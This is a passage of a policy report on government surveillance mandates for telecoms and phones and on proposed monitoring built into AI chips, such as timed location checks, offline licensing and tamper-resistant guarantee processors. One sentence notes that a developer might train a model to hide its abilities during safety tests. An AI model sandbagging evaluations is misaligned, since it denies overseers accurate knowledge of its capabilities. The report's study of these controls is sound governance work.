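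Two forecasts of lost sales drew the most attention. In August 2013 Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that American cloud computing companies could lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years. For the lower figure he assumed that they would lose about a tenth of the foreign market to competitors, and for the higher figure about a fifth. He relied partly on an industry survey in which 10 per cent of respondents outside the United States had cancelled a project with an American provider. James Staten of Forrester, a market research company, thought the losses could reach $180 billion. He also counted sales lost when American customers avoided their own country's providers, as he thought they might, and possible losses by foreign providers whose governments also spied.

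The highest of these figures is more than eight times the lowest, and all of them depended on guesses about how customers would behave. Some losses were real. In 2014, for example, the German government said it would end a contract with Verizon because of concerns about foreign surveillance. But the highest forecast is hard to reconcile with the fact that American companies went on to supply most of Europe's cloud computing. Customers may have disliked the surveillance but found that no European provider offered as much. Nvidia's customers outside China are in a similar position.

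The disclosures probably had more effect on American policy. In the spring of 2013 the Obama administration was close to backing an FBI plan to fine internet companies that could not carry out wiretap orders. The plan would have extended CALEA's approach to services that Congress had left out in 1994. The FBI argued that criminals were moving to those services and that court orders were becoming useless. The plan stalled after June, and in October 2015 the administration said it would not seek legislation for the time being. The proposal also faced technical objections unrelated to Snowden, but companies now had a commercial reason to be seen resisting. In 2014 Apple began encrypting iPhones in a way that left it unable to unlock them for the police.

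CALEA did not change, and neither did the legal basis for PRISM, which Congress has since renewed. Congress did end the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records in 2015, so exposure can end an established programme. However, that programme required carriers to hand over records, and ending it did not involve removing a feature from any network.

### Salt Typhoon

The largest known breach of American telephone networks became public in September 2024. Hackers sponsored by the Chinese government, whom investigators call Salt Typhoon, had broken into at least eight US communications companies, according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). By November 2025 officials estimated that the hacking had affected at least 600 organisations in more than 80 countries, according to Axios' *FCC rolls back telecom cybersecurity rules*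 (2025). The hackers stole correspondence from Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 election campaign, according to The Record's *FCC spikes Biden-era cyber regulations prompted by Salt Typhoon telecom breaches* (2025).

They also targeted the lawful intercept systems that carriers must maintain for the police, according to eSecurity Planet's *FCC Drops Telecom Cyber Rules Despite China Espionage Warnings*. Such systems are valuable to a foreign intelligence service because they can show whom the authorities are watching and what those people say. The 1997 paper on key recovery had warned of something close to this.

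The breach was also a less direct test of the wiretap law than it might appear. The FCC says the hackers exploited publicly known weaknesses and other avoidable faults. Those faults would have left carriers open to attack with or without CALEA. The wiretap systems the law required were a valuable target, but the evidence does not show that they gave the hackers a way in. Supporters of lawful intercept could therefore blame the carriers' security.

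In December 2024 federal cybersecurity officials advised Americans to use encrypted messaging, which neither the hackers nor the police could read in transit. The FBI had warned for years about the spread of such services. After this advice, it was harder to argue for a new law weakening them, but nobody in the government proposed switching off the intercept systems in the networks.

### A security duty withdrawn after ten months

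The FCC based its response on Section 105 of CALEA, the wiretap law, which requires carriers to ensure that interceptions on their premises take place only with lawful authority and the involvement of a carrier employee. On 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump took office, the FCC ruled that this obliged carriers to protect their networks against all unauthorised interceptions, including those by foreign hackers.

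The ruling took effect immediately. The FCC said carriers were unlikely to satisfy the law without basic measures such as changing default passwords, requiring more than a password to log in and fixing known faults. These measures had to cover the whole company because, the FCC reasoned, an attacker could enter through an office computer or a supplier and from there reach even a well-protected exchange. The FCC separately proposed requiring carriers, broadcasters, satellite companies and others to write and follow plans for managing security risks.

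In February, three trade associations for wireless, cable and broadband companies asked the FCC to reverse the ruling. EPIC, the privacy group that had helped lead the Pentium III boycott, opposed the request. In October the associations said carriers' voluntary steps included repairing faults faster, reviewing who had access to their systems and sharing more information with the government. On 20 November the FCC voted two to one to withdraw both the ruling and the proposal.

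Its chairman, Brendan Carr, called the earlier effort "neither lawful nor effective", Axios reported. The majority said Congress had required carriers to allow lawful wiretaps within a certain part of their networks, and the FCC had turned this into a power over how carriers managed every part. The majority also objected that their predecessors had not asked for public comment, and argued that working with carriers produced faster results than a single set of requirements. USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), issued with the other two associations, said the decision would let companies respond quickly to complex threats.

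The dissenting commissioner, Anna Gomez, called the January measures "the only meaningful effort this agency has advanced" since the hack was discovered. In *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025), she argued that the breach showed companies have little incentive to fix the weaknesses that led to it. Senator Maria Cantwell, who had received Gore's letter retreating from Clipper, also urged the FCC to keep the standards.

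The majority had the better legal argument, or at least the safer one. The January ruling stretched a sentence about wiretaps to cover the security of entire companies, and courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law as they did when the FCC extended CALEA to broadband. Gomez had the better policy argument, because the carriers' promises were voluntary and the same companies had failed to keep the hackers out. The dispute continued in 2026 with a congressional request for a legal decision from the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Order on Reconsideration* (2026) concerns whether the withdrawal falls under that act, which lets Congress vote down new agency rules. Neither answer would change the duty to build in wiretaps.

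The worst breach in CALEA's history thus left the access requirement unchanged, and the only obligation removed was a new one to secure the intercept systems. Police depended on those systems, and carriers had already paid for them. The carriers lobbied hard against paying for security but did not use the breach to seek CALEA's repeal. A location feature required in AI chips could likewise outlast the rules meant to keep intruders out of it, unless Congress writes both into the same statute.

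### Apple and the FBI

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shootout with police. The FBI had a warrant to search the husband's iPhone, which belonged to his employer, a county agency that consented to the search. Apple had handed over data from his online backups, but the most recent one was made several weeks before the attack. The phone was locked with a passcode, and investigators feared that wrong guesses could erase its contents.

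In February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write special software for that phone. The software would have made three changes:

- the phone would not erase its data after ten wrong guesses;
- it would not impose longer and longer delays between guesses;
- it would accept guesses from a computer, so that nobody had to type them in.

A four-digit passcode has only 10,000 possible values, and a computer can try them all in minutes once these protections are gone, so the FBI did not need Apple to break the encryption.

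The government said it was asking for help with one phone, in one terrorism case, with a judge's approval. James Comey, the FBI's director, said the bureau owed the victims a thorough investigation. Apple replied that the software would work on other phones once it existed, that prosecutors already had many more phones they wanted unlocked, and that foreign governments would demand the same help. Both descriptions were accurate, since the order covered only one phone but the legal principle behind it would have applied to many others.

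The magistrate had relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders that support their other powers. Apple argued that Congress had considered such duties in CALEA and chosen not to impose them on companies like Apple. A magistrate in New York accepted a similar argument in a drug case two weeks after the California order, so the exemptions that helped CALEA pass in 1994 were still protecting technology companies in 2016.

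No higher court settled the question. The day before a hearing in March, the Justice Department said an outside party had shown the FBI another way into the phone, and a week later the department dropped the case. Two senators drafted a bill that would have required companies to provide readable data under a court order, but it did not become law. Apple had won even though, in a Pew Research Center poll that February, 51 per cent of Americans said it should unlock the phone and 38 per cent said it should not. The other way into the phone made Apple's refusal much easier to sustain, because the government could drop the case without giving up the evidence.

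### Britain's order to Apple

The British government had a much stronger legal position, because Parliament had given it a specific power. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the means of carrying out surveillance orders. A company that receives a notice may not reveal it, as Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* explains.

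In January 2025, Apple received a Home Office notice about Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud feature that keeps encryption keys on the customer's devices so that Apple cannot read the data they protect. Without the feature, Apple holds keys to much of a customer's stored data and can hand that data over under a lawful order. The notice covered users of the feature worldwide, according to the *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025) from FIPR, a British research group on internet policy. Computer Weekly later reported on a court document, based on "assumed facts", in which the order extended to everything customers stored in iCloud.

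The Washington Post revealed the order on 7 February. Later that month Apple withdrew the feature for new users in Britain and told existing users they would have to turn it off. It did not build a way around the encryption.

A government spokesperson has since defended the notice. Quoted by Martin (2026) in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, the spokesperson pointed out that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcels or car, and said the online world should be no different. Apple had helped police and intelligence agencies for years, the spokesperson said, and the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". The government said it never has direct access to a company's systems, and that decisions about public safety should be made by elected ministers and judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies".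 Congress had passed CALEA on the same argument, that the state was only preserving access it already had.

It does not fully answer the objection to the order's reach. A British minister is accountable to British voters, so American or Indian customers whose backups became less secure would have had no say. American politicians made that complaint. President Trump compared the order to "something that you hear about with China", and Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, ordered a legal review. In July 2025 a British official told the Financial Times that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down". On 19 August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to the protected data of American citizens.

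In September the British government issued another order, the Financial Times reported on 1 October. This one was limited to British users, according to EFF (2025). Two senior British officials told the newspaper that the US administration was no longer pressing the government to withdraw the order. American pressure seems to have protected only Americans.

Apple's legal challenge has moved slowly, and much of the argument has concerned secrecy. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, dismissed Apple's first claim after "a change of circumstances", and Apple brought a second in July 2026. In a judgment of 19 November 2026, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) describe a letter in which two members of the US Congress said Britain had let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general about the dispute, but not Congress. The government told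 the tribunal that even confirming the notice's existence would damage national security. The judges disagreed and confirmed publicly that Apple had received the notice. According to Martin, they found that this would tell adversaries nothing they could not learn elsewhere. They did not decide whether the notice was lawful, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

As of early December 2026, the outcome is at best a partial victory for Apple. Customers outside Britain kept their protection, but Martin observes that Apple appears to have "effectively complied" by removing the feature in Britain, since it can once again read what new British customers store. Apple could limit the damage to Britain because the feature was an optional service that it could switch off by country. A chipmaker would find that harder with a monitoring feature built into its hardware.

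### India's orders to phone makers

On 28 November 2025, India's communications ministry ordered manufacturers to preinstall Sanchar Saathi, a state-run security app, on new phones and to make sure that nobody disabled or restricted its functions, according to Bloomberg Government's *India Scraps Phone Security App Order After Public Backlash* (2025). TechRepublic reported that the order was confidential and gave companies 90 days to comply.

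The app was meant to reduce fraud. The communications minister, Jyotiraditya Scindia, said Indians had lost 228 billion rupees to fraud in 2024 and that the government had a responsibility to get the app to everyone. He accused opposition politicians of complaining about fraud and then objecting to a remedy. The app would stay inactive unless the owner registered. Scindia told parliament that "snooping is not possible" with it, according to *Sanchar Saathi app row* (2025).

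Opposition parties and privacy groups did not believe him. They had reason to doubt him because, under the order, owners could not remove the app, so it would stay on their phones even if its functions later changed. Apple planned to tell officials that it would not comply, and sources told reporters that it accepted no such requirement in any country. The government withdrew the order on 3 December, five days after the order was dated. Jones (2025), in *Indian government uninstalls preloaded security app plan*, called this a rare reversal.

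In January 2026, after the ministry's withdrawal, the body that runs Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, asked for its own app to be preinstalled. Nearly 1.34 billion people have an Aadhaar number, and many use it for banking and airport entry, so the agency could claim that most phone owners would find the app useful. An industry group also objected to a request to preinstall a disaster-alert app, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-India's proposal to preload national ID app Aadhaar on phones faced pushback* (2026).

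Manufacturers said the Aadhaar plan would raise security problems and force them to run separate production lines for India and for export. The government dropped it in April. It was the sixth such request in two years, and the industry had opposed all six, according to *Exclusive-India drops proposal to mandate national ID app Aadhaar on smartphones* (Vengattil, Kalra and Acharya, 2026). The article also reports that India was trying to persuade companies such as Apple to make more of their phones there. A senior official said the IT ministry did not support preloading any app "unless it is considered very essential", so the government could still make similar requests.

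Indian investigators were asking telephone carriers for precise locations, but the carriers could offer only estimates based on antennas. Their trade association suggested that the government make phone manufacturers keep satellite-assisted location on at all times, with no way for the owner to turn it off. Satellite-assisted location could place a phone to within about a metre. Business Today's *Should India switch on permanent A-GPS?* (2025) reports the carriers' argument that better location data would help the police in a country with hundreds of millions of users. The carriers also wanted manufacturers to disable the message that tells owners when a carrier is requesting their location, because it warns suspects that someone is tracking them.

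Apple, Google and Samsung opposed the plan. Their trade group wrote that no other country had such a measure and that it would endanger soldiers, judges and journalists as well as suspects, according to Reuters' *India weighs greater phone-location surveillance; Apple, Google and Samsung protest* (2025). The government postponed a meeting with the industry on 5 December 2025, two days after withdrawing the Sanchar Saathi order. It had made no decision by then, and no order has become public since.

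The Indian proposal would have used much the same technology that locates people who call 911. American phones report their position when the owner asks for help, but phones in India would have done so whenever the authorities asked, without telling the owner. The carriers' role shows that industry does not always oppose monitoring mandates. Carriers already had to provide locations, and the proposal would have shifted much of that burden to other companies.

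### When a manufacturer can refuse

Apple's record suggests that refusal works best against a demand that is new and public and would hurt the company's sales abroad. The software the FBI wanted did not exist yet. Indians were already using the Sanchar Saathi app, but compulsory installation was new, and people could still download the app after the government dropped that requirement. Dropping these demands took nothing away from existing investigations or services. Publicity mattered most in Britain and India, where the orders had begun in secret. While an order stays secret, a company can contest it only in private, without help from customers or foreign politicians.

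The threat to sales in other countries explains Britain's decision better than India's. A way into iCloud accounts worldwide would have damaged Apple in every market, and Britain reportedly dropped the worldwide part of its demand. An app installed only on Indian phones would have done much less harm to sales abroad, though separate production lines would have cost money and other governments might have copied the idea. Opposition parties and the wish to attract phone factories probably influenced India's decision more.

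Russia is an exception to the pattern. Reuters notes that its government has required a state-backed communications app on all mobile phones in the country. The requirement was new and public, and took effect in September 2025. Officials presented the app, a messenger called Max, as a domestic alternative to foreign services. Apple and Samsung had already stopped supplying the Russian market because of the invasion of Ukraine, so they had no sales there to withdraw. Opposition parties also could not force the government to back down, as they had in India.

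Even before the war, Apple had compromised over a Russian law that took effect in 2021. It agreed to show buyers a list of Russian apps while they set up a new iPhone, but buyers could decline to install them. The compromise applied only in Russia. A company therefore seems more likely to give way when it can keep the feature inside one country, and publicity seems to help a manufacturer only where people can use it to put pressure on the government.

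An American mandate for AI chips would differ from all of these orders because Nvidia, which has also said publicly that it will not build in backdoors or kill switches, would be resisting its own government. Apple could ask Washington for help against London. Nvidia's best hope of outside support would be foreign customers and their governments, whose objections have less influence in Congress than American objections had in Britain. Nvidia also could not avoid the law by giving up a single foreign market.

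## How monitoring built into AI chips would work, 2023–2026

Researchers have proposed several ways to track AI chips after sale. Some would only show roughly where a chip is, while others would let a government stop it from working. When BIS tightened its chip rules in 2023, it also asked for technical ideas to support them. Early the next year, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, proposed "on-chip governance mechanisms", meaning secure features built into chips or the hardware around them. It presented them as an alternative to ever-wider export bans, which risked alienating partner countries and pushing American companies out of supply chains.

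The table lists the main options, starting with those that need no change to the chip.

| Option | What outsiders learn | What they can do | Change to the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company certification | The company's word that it still controls the chips | Investigate | None |
| Site audit | Which chips are in a building that day | Investigate | None |
| Response-time location check | The rough region of a chip that is online | Investigate | Firmware and software update |
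| Offline licensing | The chip's identity and whatever the application asks | Withhold the next licence, which stops the chip | Firmware update, or a new chip for better security |
| Guarantee processor (flexHEG) | Whatever the agreed rules call for, such as how much computing a model used | Set rules that the hardware enforces | An extra processor and a sealed enclosure |

### Measuring distance by response time

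No signal can travel faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the message and times the reply:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond (ms) in optical fibre. If a landmark sends a chip a message and receives the reply 10 ms later, the message took at most 5 ms to reach the chip, so the chip is somewhere inside a circle with a radius of 1,000 km around the landmark. With several landmarks, the chip must be where all their circles overlap.

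IAPS illustrated the method with real network timings. A signal between Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka took 4.665 ms each way, which puts the chip within 933 km of the landmark and makes it implausible that the chip is in China. A signal between Shanghai and Osaka took 24.24 ms, which gives a radius of 4,848 km. Shanghai is only about 1,400 km from Osaka, but internet traffic takes indirect routes and meets delays. A chip declared to be in Tokyo but actually in Shanghai would fail the check, though the result would not show where it was.

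Satellite positioning is more precise, but GPS signals do not penetrate data centres well and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

If a chip fails the check, the landmark's operator can only ask the owner for an explanation or tell the authorities, who can send an inspector.

### Why only a quick reply is strong evidence

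Whoever controls a chip's network connection can delay its replies but cannot make them travel faster than light, so they can make the chip seem farther from a landmark than it is, but not nearer. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is close. A slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away, because network congestion can also delay replies from a chip that is where it is supposed to be. Landmarks are therefore most useful near the places where chips are supposed to be.

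The limit holds only if no signal can travel faster than the speed used in the formula. Signals can travel faster through air or space than through fibre, so a cautious regulator would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per ms. A 10 ms reply would then give a radius of 1,500 km instead of 1,000 km. The stricter rule would also produce more inconclusive results. IAPS's experiments suggested that chips fairly close to a landmark might fail to prove they were close more than half the time, although better calibration could reduce the failures. Repeating the check also helps, because congestion can only add time, which makes the fastest reply the most informative.

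In South Korea, a location check would depend heavily on where the landmark is. Seoul is about 390 km from China across the Yellow Sea, according to *AI Compute Governance Verifying AI Chip Location*, a 2024 online post. At fibre speed, a reply to a landmark there would have to arrive within 3.9 ms to rule out China, but traffic between two of Microsoft's South Korean data centre regions typically took 10 ms. A chip in the south of the country could therefore fail a check from Seoul and would need a closer landmark. Malaysia, a common transit point for smuggled chips, is an easier case because it is well over 1,000 km from mainland China.

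Combining measurements from several landmarks is also difficult when traffic takes unpredictable routes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an alternative that uses past timings from each landmark to estimate the chip's most likely position. This could narrow the search, but a likely position is weaker evidence than a physical limit on where the chip can be.

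The method works only when a chip is running and online. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note that it gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, when smugglers may divert them. Officials might later notice a diverted chip because it never responded, but a chip that had failed or was still in its box would not respond either. To tell which missing responses are suspicious, officials would need a register of who owns each chip and where it should be.

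### Tests on real chips

Transformer reported that by 2025 researchers had demonstrated a basic version of the check on Nvidia H100 chips, using ordinary Google Cloud servers as landmarks. Alpay and Alpay (2026) give more detailed measurements in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They wanted to let people who rent GPUs check a provider's claims about the hardware and its location without the provider's help.

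To locate a B200, one of Nvidia's recent chips, researchers took timings from 169 probes in a public measurement network. They discarded one probe because its reply was impossibly fast for its registered location. Timings from the other 168 placed the chip within 44 km of the data centre where the provider said it was, and ruled out all 11 false locations they tested. The nearest probe recorded a round trip of 0.79 ms, which puts the chip within 79 km of that probe.

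The results were less precise where landmarks were sparse. A test with 167 probes placed an older V100 chip only within 270 km of its stated site, because the nearest useful probe was farther away. Another run had only 30 usable landmarks, and its smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. That run could rule out New York and Mumbai, but timing alone could not distinguish Sofia, the claimed location, from Reykjavik.

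*The Chip Security Act*, by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, says that response-time checks can locate a chip to within about 50 miles. The B200's 79 km (49-mile) circle matches that, but the V100 result was accurate only to about 170 miles. The precision comes from the landmark network, so a government could not get it from the chip update alone. Nobody in these tests was trying to hide a chip, so they show that the measurement can work under good conditions, but not how well it would work against a determined smuggler.

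### Proving which chip replied

A timed reply is useless if it could have come from another computer. Modern AI chips carry a private key, a secret number unique to each chip, and the manufacturer keeps a matching public key. The landmark sends a random number, the chip signs it with its private key, and the landmark checks the signature with the public key. A recording of an earlier reply would fail because the number changes each time. This is a form of remote attestation, which companies already use to show that a chip is genuine and has the latest security updates, as *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains.

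The person under suspicion has the chip. If they extracted its private key, they could have another device answer from the approved location. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that Nvidia did not design its key protection to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access. Because each chip has its own key, a smuggler would have to repeat the attack for every chip, making the attack much less attractive for a shipment of thousands.

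Tee and Happel tried to avoid needing a stored key. Chips of the same model differ slightly because no manufacturing process is perfect. Their program makes parts of a chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed acts as a fingerprint. Before sale, the manufacturer would record the fingerprints the chip produces from a set of starting numbers. Later, a server would send the chip one of those numbers and compare the new fingerprint with the recorded one.

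They tested 24 rented Nvidia H200s, running the program ten times with each of two starting numbers. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and using the better match from two runs raised the figure to 100 per cent. But a regulator would have to tell millions of chips apart, over years of use and at different temperatures. Alpay and Alpay found that a different kind of fingerprint hardly changed during six hours of heavy use. That is encouraging, but six hours is very short compared with a chip's working life.

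Speed is a bigger obstacle. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, hundreds of times longer than a typical signal's journey. If the run time varied by 1 per cent, or 29 ms, the distance estimate would be uncertain by about 2,900 km. For now, the technique is more promising for confirming a chip's identity than for measuring its location.

Because the chips already have keys, manufacturers would mainly have to update the firmware and add software to communicate with the landmarks. IAPS originally thought a few dozen landmarks would be enough and that the whole system might cost less than $1 million for several years. Its later estimate, reported by Transformer, was 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. Using that estimate, Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of the network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus under $1 million to develop the firmware. The highest annual figure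 is about the price of 370 H100s.

Estimates of the time needed vary more. IAPS thought it could take as little as six months, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated two to four years. Nvidia had developed its own location software by December 2025, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025), so the shorter estimate looks more realistic for a basic version. A network that could withstand attacks on both its servers and the chips would probably take longer.

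### Offline licensing

A location check leaves a chip working wherever it is. Offline licensing would stop any chip that did not have current permission to run. Researchers at CNAS and the research organisation RAND proposed the idea, and Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a simple version that manufacturers could deliver as a firmware update:

1. The owner sends the chip's identification number to a regulator. An email would do, so the chip does not need an internet connection.
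2. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence with its private key. The licence names one chip and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work.
3. The owner loads the licence. The chip checks the signature and confirms that it has not used the same licence before.
4. The chip permanently records the licence as used and adds the cycles to its allowance.
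5. The allowance falls as the chip runs. At zero the chip stops until the owner loads another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. A B200 runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last just under six days of continuous use. In his simplest design, switching the chip off would erase any unused cycles.

The regulator would learn which chips were still requesting licences and could ask applicants about their location and purpose, but it would not see the chips' data. Its power would come from being able to refuse a licence. Under offline licensing, a chip stops working when no new licence arrives, so its owner could not keep it running by disconnecting it. Disconnecting a chip does defeat a conventional kill switch, which has to send the chip a signal.

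This makes the design effective against stolen and smuggled chips, but an office closure, a software fault or a diplomatic dispute could also interrupt lawful owners' work. A foreign customer would need American approval for as long as it used the chip, whereas an ordinary export licence requires approval only at the time of sale. Longer licences would reduce the disruption but would also let a smuggled chip run for longer.

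Petrie argued that chipmakers could distribute licences on the regulator's behalf but should not decide who gets them, because they have a commercial interest in the decision. He also suggested requiring several regulators to sign each licence, so that someone who stole one regulator's key could not forge licences.

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a robust firmware version would take about six months to develop, and wrote that public documents implied the H100 already had the necessary security features. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, however, judged that the H100's defence against reinstalling old firmware was probably not secure enough, so the scheme might need new chips.

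How secure these features need to be depends on their purpose. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes chips that deactivate when someone moves them without permission, says such features don't have to be perfectly secure, as long as they reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. That standard is sensible for export controls, since having to spend heavily on unlocking each chip reduces a smuggler's profit, but it is a poor one for an arms-control treaty, because a government might consider the expense worthwhile.

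Petrie (2025) later proposed a stronger design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, with thousands of small licence-checking circuits spread across the chip. Each would control a simple but essential operation, such as addition or data routing, and would block it when the circuit's allowance ran out. An attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without breaking the chip. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. In the main design the chip stores only the authority's public key, so it holds no secret to steal.

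Designing new chips takes years, however, and replacing those already in use takes longer. A fault in the circuits could stop legitimate work. The scheme would also concentrate much power in the private keys that sign licences. A thief could use them to approve any chip, and if someone destroyed every copy, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places and dividing authority among independent parties. The 1997 critics of key recovery warned about similar collections of valuable secrets. Stolen licensing keys would not expose anyone's messages. But losing the keys could shut down data centres, whereas no failure by Clipper's escrow agents could have shut down telephones.

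### A guarantee processor with shared rules

The most ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), would seal each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that checks how the chip is used. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues set out the idea in an interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), and developed it for ARIA, a British government research agency, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025).

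The main purpose of the monitoring is to let rival states check each other's promises about AI. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the example of a promise to put powerful models into wide use only after someone has evaluated their risks to international security and found them manageable. Inspectors could check this directly, but they might also learn military or commercial secrets.

The second processor, called the guarantee processor, would sit between the AI chip and everything outside it. It could read all the data and instructions going in and out, and sign statements about them. A country could then prove that it had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount or handing over the model. The processor could also enforce rules, for example by blocking a large training run that did not include certain safety tests.

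If anyone tampered with the enclosure, sensors would trigger the erasure of its secret keys. A stricter version would also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

Who learned what would depend on who set the rules. That could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states (a minimum number that had to agree). An owner in full control could use the hardware to protect a valuable model from theft. Under a quorum, a company might need several governments' consent for a large training run. The guarantee processor could also block the chip unless it received new firmware about every three months. The designers want regular updates to keep the system secure, but the deadline would give whoever issued the firmware similar power to a licensing authority.

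The whole flexHEG design would be open to inspection, unlike Clipper's cipher, which was secret. But a published design does not prove that a factory followed it. Every government involved would also need to be satisfied that the supply chain is secure. For most advanced chips, that chain runs through TSMC.

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the system could make location checks unnecessary because the same rules would apply wherever the chip was. That depends on an enclosure that can withstand tampering by a government with the chip in its own laboratory, which is much harder than stopping a smuggler. A developer might also train a model to hide its abilities during some of the proposed safety tests, which hardware cannot easily prevent.

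Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, though early versions may be less secure and support only simpler rules. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider both retrofitting hardware to existing designs and building it into new ones. But *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) finds that current commercial GPUs still lack a trustworthy way to monitor their own use. Legislators could ask for research on flexHEG now but could not yet require companies to install it.

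FlexHEG's designers expect customers who want better protection for AI models to fund some of the early development, and export controls to provide another incentive. The Trusted Platform Module spread in a similar way, but its owners kept their own keys. Customers who bought flexHEG for security might object if a government later took control of its rules.

### Site audits and company certification

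Governments can check on chips without changing them. Inspectors can visit a data centre, compare serial numbers with export records and confirm that the equipment is running. They need not examine every chip. If a share *f* of the chips is missing and inspectors choose *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a tenth of the chips are missing, inspectors who check a sample of 30 will find at least one missing about 96 per cent of the time. If only one in a hundred is missing, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and inspectors need to check about 300 chips to raise it to 95 per cent. The calculation assumes that they have an accurate list of the chips that should be there and can recognise a fake.

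In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald write that the alleged scheme used non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers that were already gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

An audit also covers only the time of the inspection. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Representative Foster described a data centre in Singapore that Nvidia had inspected and found in order. He said that when the company returned a week or two later, the building was empty.

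Visits are expensive, and BIS has few people to make them. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not be quite enough. They suggest accrediting private auditors, but no system for doing so exists yet. Live video tours would cost less than visits but would be easier to fake.

Another of their proposals is to ask owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Removing a few chips should not disrupt a data centre much, because operators already replace faulty ones. A study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45 per cent were replaced each year. But embassies would need secure storage and staff who could spot a substituted chip.

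Company certification is even cheaper. A company headquartered in the United States, for example, could certify that it or a subsidiary still has secure control of the chips. This could work well for a large cloud provider that runs its own data centres and has a lot to lose from a false statement, but it would be weak evidence from a reseller that might disappear after a single deal. Audits and certification are also the practical choices for data centres kept offline for security reasons, because a response-time check cannot work there.

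A method that requires no changes to the chip can be more intrusive than one that does. Avellar and Grunewald class site inspections as invasive because an inspector has to enter the customer's building, but they class response-time location checks as not invasive. Customers might still prefer inspections if they worry about hidden functions in the hardware, or location checks if they worry about trade secrets.

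The methods also work better together. Avellar and Grunewald suggest running location checks continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. Inspectors could also check a chip's identity using its private key, which is much harder to counterfeit than a sticker. Existing chips can do this, and it would not require them to send reports between visits.

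## Objections from Nvidia, China and security experts, 2025–2026

After the Chip Security Act reached Congress in May 2025, Nvidia, the Chinese government and security specialists all objected to monitoring features in AI chips, though not all to the same ones. Nvidia wrote mainly about kill switches. China's internet regulator complained of both tracking and remote shutdown in a chip that Nvidia said had neither. Security specialists criticized both the bill's location check and the stronger controls that might follow it.

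### Nvidia's statement against kill switches

According to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025), Nvidia set out its position in an August 2025 blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., a former US government cybersecurity official. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that the company published the post in English and Chinese, days after a Chinese regulator summoned its executives. CPO Magazine thought Nvidia was addressing American lawmakers at least as much as China.

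Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* starts with the many places where its GPUs run, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. Nvidia argued that if a chip can be disabled remotely, anyone who learns how to do it can shut the chip down. Good security uses several layers so that no single weakness can bring down a system, and Nvidia described a kill switch as a single weakness by design. When researchers found Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, governments and companies hurried to remove them. Nvidia argued that a mandate would instead make companies add flaws on purpose.

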